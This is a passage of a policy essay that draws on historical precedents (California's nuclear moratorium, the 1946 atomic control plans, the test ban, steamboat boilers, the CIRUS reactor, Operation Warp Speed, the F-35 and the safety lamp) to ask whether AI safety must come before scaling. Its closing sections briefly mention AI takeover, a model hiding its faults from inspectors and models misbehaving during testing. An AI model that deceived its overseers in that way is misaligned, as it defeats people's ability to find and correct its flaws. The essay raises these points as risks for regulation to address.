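California's 1976 law sets a much more exact precondition. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), the state's Energy Commission may not approve a new nuclear plant until it finds that someone has demonstrated a way to permanently dispose of highly radioactive waste and that the federal government has approved that method. The commission must report this finding to the legislature, which can reject it.

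Legislators passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a stricter measure that voters rejected that June. Proposition 15 would have made California judge whether a disposal method was safe. The law left that judgment to the federal government and required only that an approved method exist.

Two utilities sued in 1978 to overturn California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, arguing that federal law gave Washington control over nuclear power. The Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, and said that a state moratorium based on safety would be invalid. But it upheld California's law because it accepted the state's explanation that the law's purpose was economic. Plants kept their used fuel in pools, which might fill up and force reactors to shut, so nobody could predict what a new plant would cost until there was somewhere to send the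 waste. The legal scholar Tarlock (1983) approved of the outcome but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on when federal law overrides a state's.

Of the four senses of "must", California's nuclear moratorium uses the one in which Y without X would be unacceptable, where Y is new nuclear plants and X is an approved way to dispose of their waste. The official reason is cost, but many supporters have always cared more about the danger. In April 2026 a group that defends the law said that it depended on finding a "safe disposal method" (Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*). If the federal government approved a method, the official condition might be met while many of the law's supporters remained unconvinced. They could then ask legislators to reject the commission's finding.

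Nobody has had to face that situation, because the commission has never made the finding, as the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) records. The federal government was supposed to start taking used fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but the project ran into technical and legal problems, delays and rising costs, and the country still has no permanent repository.

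The utilities could do little to meet the condition, because they couldn't approve a repository and California's ban gave Nevada no reason to accept one. The law also has no provision for what happens if the federal government never acts, so the delay it imposed in 1976 has become a fifty-year ban.

It is less clear how many plants the law stopped. It probably had some effect in its early years, since a federal trial court found that the law made further investment too risky and that the utilities would revive their plans if it were struck down. It may have very little effect today. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental lawyer who helped defend the law before the Supreme Court, said that no California power company had "the slightest interest" in building more plants, because of their cost and inflexibility.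 The state's three largest utilities were less dismissive, but none had asked to build one.

The law also exempted some plants, including Diablo Canyon, which began operating in 1985 and 1986. Diablo Canyon still produces almost 9% of the electricity generated in California, and it continues to produce waste that has no permanent disposal site.

In February 2026 a bill proposed letting the state approve reactor designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005. Legislators removed that part before the bill's first committee hearing in April. The version that became law on 30 September keeps the ban and orders a study of nuclear power by January 2028. The study must recommend changes to state law, including to the waste condition, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026). If the law had required a review of the condition every ten years, legislators would have first reviewed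 it in 1986.

### Two plans for the atomic bomb

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The United Nations set up a commission that year to propose ways to keep atomic energy peaceful.

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the American plan on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, inspect the rest, and control the supply of uranium. No great power would be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon.

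Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first agree to outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would have six months to pass laws punishing violators (National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*). They would work out a system of supervision afterwards.

Each side had good reason to fear moving first. A 1972 study for the U.S. Congress reports that the American army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. This made the bomb more important to American defence. The Americans risked destroying their bombs, and so giving up their main advantage, only for the Soviet Union to break its promise to admit inspectors.

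Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. It would have been outvoted in the new authority, and it could not be sure that Washington would ever judge the system good enough to justify disarming. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

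When two parties fear moving first, they can try taking turns. Suppose whoever goes first risks losing 100 units if the other side cheats. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps and each waits for the other after every step, neither ever risks much more than 10. Baruch proposed that control take effect in stages.

Atomic disarmament was hard to divide into equal steps. Once the United States had explained its secrets and the Soviet Union had shown inspectors where its factories were, neither could undo the disclosure. The last steps also carried much more risk than the first, because a country that kept only a few hidden bombs after everyone else had disarmed would have kept most of the military value of its arsenal.

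The plan also shortened the warning that countries would get. Baruch thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch. But the authority's plants would be spread around the world, and a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months. So he insisted on quick punishment that nobody could veto.

At the end of 1946, the commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks were deadlocked by 1948.

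The dispute over order was an obstacle, but probably not the decisive one. The two sides also disagreed about the veto, about how freely inspectors could travel, and about whether an international body should own anything, an idea Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the control system should take effect at the same time. This removed much of the argument about order, but the two sides still did not reach an agreement.

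Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before either plan existed. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin expected the Americans to keep theirs. If so, no ordering of the steps would have worked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

A government that doesn't want an agreement can use a demand that the other side go first as an excuse, and to outsiders this looks the same as a sincere fear of going first. Offering to move simultaneously helps to distinguish the two, because a government that was only afraid of going first should be interested, while one that never wanted a deal will usually find another objection.

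### The partial test ban

By the late 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons so often that radioactive fallout had become a major public concern. In 1958 they began negotiating a ban on all tests and stopped testing while they talked. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

The negotiators disagreed mainly about verification. An open-air test scatters radioactive dust that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismometer. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, would allow no more than three.

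In this dispute, unlike in the usual case, the step being delayed was a ban, so insisting on X first meant that the dangerous activity continued. Insisting on verification before an AI agreement has the same effect.

The three governments got past the disagreement in August 1963 by signing a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could already check on the others. They left underground tests for later, and stated in the treaty's preamble that they sought to end all tests permanently.

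The treaty had a clear benefit. All three countries stopped testing in the open air, and the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere soon peaked and began to fall. France and China didn't sign. France continued open-air tests until 1974 and China until 1980, but they tested far less than the two superpowers had.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 1,000 further tests underground, roughly twice as many as before it, and kept developing new warheads. President Kennedy had contributed to this outcome by promising his military chiefs a vigorous underground testing programme, which helped win their support for the treaty.

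The partial ban may also have made a full ban less likely. The public had mainly feared fallout, and once it declined, fewer people demanded an end to testing. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Countries didn't sign a full ban until 1996, and it has never come into force.

Whether this cost was worth paying depends on how likely a full ban was in 1963. Let v be the share of a full ban's benefits that the partial ban provides, p the chance of getting a full ban by holding out, and q the chance of still getting one after accepting the partial ban. Ignoring delays, accepting is better if

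v + q × (1 − v) > p

Suppose the partial ban provided 40% of the benefits and reduced the chance of a full ban to 10%. The left side is then 46%, so holding out would have been slightly better with a 50% chance of a full ban, but much worse with a 30% chance.

The lower figure seems more realistic. Five years of talks had failed, and the two sides disagreed about how inspections would work as well as how many there should be. A full ban would also have needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and it would have ruled out the underground testing programme that had reassured the military. The partial ban was probably a good deal, but it would have been better for its supporters if it had set a date by which the signatories had to extend it to underground tests, since better seismometers alone didn't persuade them to.

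### What the cases have in common

In all five cases, something close to Y went ahead. Biologists continued most recombinant DNA experiments, embryo research continued, Diablo Canyon opened, both superpowers built bombs during the talks, and weapons tests moved underground. Supporters of a strict order for AI should expect similar exceptions and decide beforehand which they could accept.

The wait also tended to go better when the people who wanted Y could bring about X themselves. Biologists could build safer laboratories, but California's utilities couldn't approve a waste repository, and no embryologist could create a public consensus. In 1946 each side's X depended on its main rival. Defining X precisely was not enough. California's condition was far more exact than the one for gene editing, but nobody met either one.

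None of the five cases shows people waiting decades and then going ahead because they had met the condition. The longest successful wait for most of the held-back work was the seven months before Asilomar. This is discouraging for plans that would hold back superintelligence until 2040 or later, though it doesn't prove they must fail.

Five cases can't support a general law, especially when they are famous, because people remember conflicts and dramatic meetings more readily than waits that went smoothly. For instance, drug companies routinely spend years on trials before they may sell a medicine, and hardly anybody thinks of this as holding a technology back. Including a hundred such drugs would make strict order look much more successful, while a list of technologies that rivals developed in secret might make it look worse.

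Recombinant DNA, the one clear success, involved few laboratories, a common funder, a short wait and an achievable X, so the case can't show which of these advantages mattered most or whether three would have been enough. AI now helps to design its own successors, which none of the five technologies could do, so any estimate of how long a wait can last is less reliable.

A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments shows that scientists have voluntarily paused promising research, and California's restriction on new nuclear plants shows that a temporary condition can turn into a lasting ban. To learn how often either happens, researchers would need to choose their cases before knowing how each one ended.

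## Technologies whose safety came during or after growth

Most technologies spread without anyone requiring that they be made safe first. Americans travelled by steamboat for about 30 years before federal law required boiler inspections, and railway workers were still coupling cars by hand in the 1890s. Supporters of continued scaling can point to such cases as evidence that people make a technology safe by using it. In other cases, people discovered too late that they couldn't undo the damage.

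### Steamboat boilers

An explosion near Memphis killed perhaps 60 people in 1830. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society of craftsmen and scientists in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how its researchers watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that a slow rise in pressure was just as deadly as a sudden one, although rivermen believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler. They also found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although one steam engineer thought the water turned into explosive steam.

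The Institute had recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties by 1837. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House refused to act until after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April, killing more than 100 people.

The law that followed, the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), required an inspector to examine each boiler every six months and certify that it was sound, but gave no method for judging soundness. Owners paid inspectors $5 per visit, and the Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that some inspectors issued certificates without boarding the boat. The committee also warned that the law could cause explosions by requiring captains to open the safety valve at every stop, which could leave hot metal without water to cool it unless the crew kept pumping.

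The committee had counted 103 explosions, which had killed 886 people. It rejected the argument that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe, because "insurance diminishes their hazard, without abating that of the public". Mark Zuckerberg's claim that AI companies already have enough incentive to make their models safe faces a similar objection.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law. Every year, inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers by filling them with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Boats needed gauges and a water supply that worked even when the boat was stopped, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control. A boat that didn't comply could not get a licence to carry passengers.

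Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, measured how well the two laws worked on the western rivers. The table shows averages of their yearly rates per 100 million miles travelled by passengers and crew.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths from explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before either law | 3.5 | 27 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 0.9 | 8.8 |
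| 1853–1860, under the second law | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the first law, although it looks successful here. Builders and crews had been gradually making boilers safer since the 1820s. One important improvement was a pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked.

The second law had a large effect. If the earlier trend had continued, about 131 boilers would have exploded over the next eight years, but only 47 did. The yearly gap between the projected and actual numbers shrank from about 17 explosions in 1853 to about 4 in 1860, so the law may mainly have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

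Steamboat travel also grew faster than it became safer. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 30 people in 1825 and about 240 in 1852, even though the danger per mile had fallen by 80%.

The research took a long time to reach the people who needed it. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1840 the Senate committee was still blaming explosions on water flowing back over hot metal, an explanation much like the theory the experiments had contradicted. In 1849 the Patent Office distributed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Institute's.

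So safety came after growth for steamboats as a whole, but under the 1852 law no individual boat could carry passengers until its boilers had passed the test. The rule still depended on the people carrying it out. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which inspectors had recently certified, exploded with a hastily patched boiler and far too many people aboard, killing more than 1,100.

### Railway couplers and brakes

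In the 1880s American trainmen stepped between moving freight cars to join them and climbed onto the roofs to work the brakes. By 1893 accidents were injuring one trainman in nine each year and killing one in 115 (McDonald, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, 1993). These accidents cost employers little. Around 1900, only about half of fatal injuries to workers led to any compensation, and those payments averaged about half a year's pay (Aldrich, *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*).

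By the late 1880s, inventors had developed an automatic coupler and a brake suitable for long freight trains. Railroads began to install them because they also saved labour. But a coupler is of little use unless the next car has a matching one, and cars often travelled on other companies' lines, so each railroad gained more if the others installed them too. The government's first accident statistics, published in 1889–1890, showed how dangerous the old methods were.

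The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 gave railroads until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and enough power brakes to control each train. Regulators then let them delay full compliance until August 1900.

Coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753 in 1893. In 1908 they killed 198 and injured 3,116, although railroads employed over 50% more trainmen. The death rate per trainman fell by about 60% and the injury rate by more than three-quarters. The law requiring automatic couplers doesn't account for all of the decline, since some railroads had started installing them before it passed.

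More trainmen were killed and hurt because of the delay. If coupling had been as safe in 1899 and 1900 as it was in 1901, about 80 fewer would have died and about 4,600 fewer would have been hurt, though railroads may not have been able to refit every car sooner.

The law also dealt with only some of the dangers. Between 1895 and 1901 the death rate from coupling fell from 1.20 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen, and deaths from falls and overhead obstructions also became rarer. But the rate from all other causes rose from about 2.8 to 4.5, so the job became more dangerous overall. Aldrich credits the long decline in work accidents that began around 1910 more to laws that made employers pay for them. After 1908, the cost of a worker's death to a railroad rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

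### Civil nuclear exports

In 1946, while the American and Soviet governments argued over whether control or disarmament should come first, the U.S. Congress wrote a sequencing claim into law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for sharing industrial nuclear information only once "effective and enforceable safeguards against its use for destructive purposes" could be devised.

That order lasted eight years. It didn't stop the Soviet Union or Britain from building bombs, and the United States risked losing influence to other suppliers. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. In 1954 Congress kept the ban on exchanging secret nuclear data before international safeguards existed, but allowed exceptions for authorised cooperation.

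In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed to run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would inspect such reactors, was founded in 1957. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement with Canada had minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive.

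Reactors like CIRUS produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. India extracted plutonium from CIRUS's used fuel and exploded a device in May 1974. It called the explosion peaceful but has since admitted testing a weapon design (Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

The promise did not define "peaceful," and India insisted that the word could cover explosives. Schneider noted in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent after the test, that the United States had rejected this reading in 1970. The reactor had been running for ten years by then.

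Exporters became stricter after the test, and the National Security Archive records that India lost much of its foreign technical help. A 1978 American law made exports conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, credited the CIRUS affair with bringing about the law.

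These rules protected later exports but could not undo earlier ones. India kept its plutonium and its engineers' experience, and CIRUS ran until 2010. Pakistan had an active weapons programme by the mid-1970s. It had started the programme after losing a war with India in 1971, before India's test, but the test gave it another reason to continue.

A strict order might only have delayed India, which had capable scientists and could have looked for other suppliers. Exports also gave countries a reason to accept inspectors. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, consider those inspections vital to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But suppliers had better choices than refusing all exports or relying on a promise. The Soviet Union, for example, often required customers to return used fuel so that they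 could not keep the plutonium in it.

### Operation Warp Speed

Vaccine makers normally finish one stage of trials before paying for the next, and build up production only when they expect approval. In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to do much of this work at the same time. Moderna's vaccine shows which steps overlapped and which waited:

| Step | Date in 2020 | What it waited for |
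|---|---|---|
| First small safety trial | 16 March | Laboratory work, while some animal studies continued |
| Agreement to expand manufacturing | 1 May | Nothing from the human trials |
| Second trial | 29 May | Early safety data, while the first trial continued |
| Trial with 30,000 people | 27 July | Encouraging early results, while both earlier trials continued |
| US order for 100 million doses, worth about $1.5 billion | 11 August | No evidence yet that the vaccine prevented Covid |
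| Emergency authorisation | 18 December | Proof of efficacy, and about two months of safety data on at least half the participants |

The large trial compared two groups of equal size. By the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had developed Covid, compared with 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 11/185).

The government risked money on early production but did not give the vaccine to the public until it had those results. Suppose it spends $1.5 billion on early production of a vaccine that has a 50% chance of failing. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use, the spending is worthwhile if getting a working vaccine earlier would save at least 150 people. Covid was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

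Some of the bets failed. Merck abandoned its vaccines that January. A factory in Baltimore contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine large enough for up to 15 million doses, but quality checks caught the mistake before anyone received them.

Even a large trial could miss a rare danger. In April 2021 regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. The company had vaccinated about 22,000 people in its main trial, so at that rate the trial had about a one-in-fifty chance of including a single case. Regulators could find the problem only after wide use, but they were watching for such problems and could stop the injections within a day.

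### The F-35

The US military ordered its first production F-35 fighter jets in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. It expected to save time by producing the jets while still testing them. But tests revealed cracks in the structure, a hook that failed to catch the cable used for landing on aircraft carriers, and unfinished software. Mechanics had to modify jets that the military had already bought.

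In 2012, a senior Pentagon official called the early start of F-35 fighter jet production "acquisition malpractice". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated in 2013 that the military would buy 289 of the jets, for about $58 billion, before developmental flight tests ended. The estimated cost of retrofitting early jets was about $1.7 billion, or about 3% of the purchase price, not counting the delays and the time jets spent in workshops.

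GAO found the same problem in American missile defence. The military deployed a new interceptor before it had passed an intercept test. After two failed tests, the expected cost of showing that it worked rose from under $250 million to more than $1 billion.

The F-35 needed many late changes that required a lot of rework, and overlapping development with production works worst under those conditions. Vaccine makers could discard a failed product, but the military had no other new fighter to replace the F-35, and jobs in dozens of states depended on building it.

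The programme did have a rule that full-rate production had to wait for realistic combat testing. But by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, the manufacturer had already built about 1,000 jets at what was officially a low rate. The rule was formally followed but delayed very little, because it allowed too much production before the tests.

### The miners' safety lamp

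Miners in the early nineteenth century worked by the light of candles, which could ignite the methane that seeps out of coal. An explosion at Felling, in north-east England, killed 92 people in 1812. Three years later the chemist Humphry Davy designed a lamp with fine wire gauze around the flame. The gauze carried away heat, so the flame usually could not ignite the gas outside.

Mines began using Davy's lamp in 1816, but deaths did not fall. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that accidents had killed 447 people in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after.

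Historians disagree about why. David Albury and Joseph Schwartz argued in the 1980s that mine owners used the lamp to reach coal in places that had been too gassy to work. The geographer John Adams later presented the lamp as a classic case of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. Defenders of the lamp reply that mines were employing more people and producing more coal, that earlier records missed many deaths, and that miners often also used candles or opened their lamps for more light.

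The death toll alone can't settle this. If coal output grew by 30% between the two periods, deaths per ton fell by about 8%, even though total deaths rose by 20%. Both sides may be partly right, since the lamp could have made each mine safer while encouraging owners to open mines that were more dangerous.

A safety measure that prevents a share s of accidents leaves people worse off overall if their exposure to the danger grows by more than

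1 / (1 − s)

A lamp that prevents 60% of explosions would increase deaths if miners spent more than 2.5 times as long as before in equally gassy places. Miners might still accept this for enough pay, but in 1816 the owners took most of the gain, although the miners bore the risk.

Risk compensation is often too weak to cancel a safety measure's benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had offset American car safety rules by driving less carefully. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives, and they found no significant sign of riskier driving. Risk compensation is likely to be stronger when a safety measure removes the main reason not to do something profitable.

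### Which of these AI resembles

These cases, like those in the previous section, were chosen because they are instructive, so we can't infer from them how often late safety work succeeds. But their differences help explain why it worked better in some cases than in others.

| Case | Could people repair the harm? | Were failures visible early? | Could people change what was already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
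| Boilers | Not for the dead, but each explosion was local | Yes, though the causes were unclear | Yes, by adding pumps and gauges |
| Railway equipment | Not for the dead and disabled, but each accident was local | Yes, though national statistics came late | Yes, over several years |
| Nuclear exports | No, because India kept the plutonium and the knowledge | No, the test came 14 years after the reactor started | Hardly, because India controlled the reactor |
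| Covid vaccines | Mostly, since failed vaccines wasted money before they reached the public | Mostly, but rare side effects appeared only in wide use | Yes, doctors could stop using them |
| F-35 | Mostly, at a high price | Yes, but only after production had started | Yes, with expensive retrofits |
| Safety lamp | Not for the dead, but each explosion was local | Explosions were, but the lamp's overall effect was not | Yes, by improving ventilation |

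*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compared steam engines with software that controls dangerous machinery. Many AI failures also resemble boiler explosions, in that they do limited damage and people notice them. A developer can also change a model on its own computers faster than any railroad could refit its cars. Gans's advice to learn through use is sensible for these failures, but the comparison with boilers fails for an AI takeover or for a model that hides its faults from inspectors.

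Rival AI companies also resemble the railroads, since each gains more from safety work if the others do it too. A law that applies to all of them can encourage this work, and so can making accidents more expensive for whoever causes them. But liability can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue it.

A model whose weights anyone can download is more like CIRUS, because its maker can't recall the copies or impose new conditions on their owners. Supporters of open release can reply that a model is soon out of date, while the reactor was useful for 50 years. That reply is good if the worry is losing a competitive lead, but much weaker if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because it will still be able to when better models exist.

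Operation Warp Speed, under which companies manufactured COVID-19 vaccines while still testing them, is the most attractive precedent for parallel work. An AI developer could similarly prepare a model's safeguards while training it, and release the model only after it passes its tests. But some safeguards have to come before training, because a model can be stolen or misbehave during testing, when a vaccine would be sitting harmlessly in storage.

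AI developers have an advantage over the F-35's builders when they can fix a problem with a software update, but not when the fault comes from months of training or when customers depend on a flawed model. They could also repeat the F-35 program's mistake with labels. A rule that restricts only "full release" would achieve little if a company could offer the same model to millions of people as a preview.

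The safety lamp suggests that an effective safeguard can increase total harm if it encourages people to take more risks. If a classifier blocks 90% of attempts to misuse a model, but the company then offers a version that attracts more than ten times as many equally dangerous attempts, more will succeed than before the classifier was added. Whether companies would respond this way is disputed, and an unsafe rival might have served those users anyway. A rule can guard against this increase in harm by limiting the total risk a company creates, as well as requiring particular safeguards. In 1855, British law similarly required mines to have enough ventilation to make the gas harmless, whatever lamps the miners carried.
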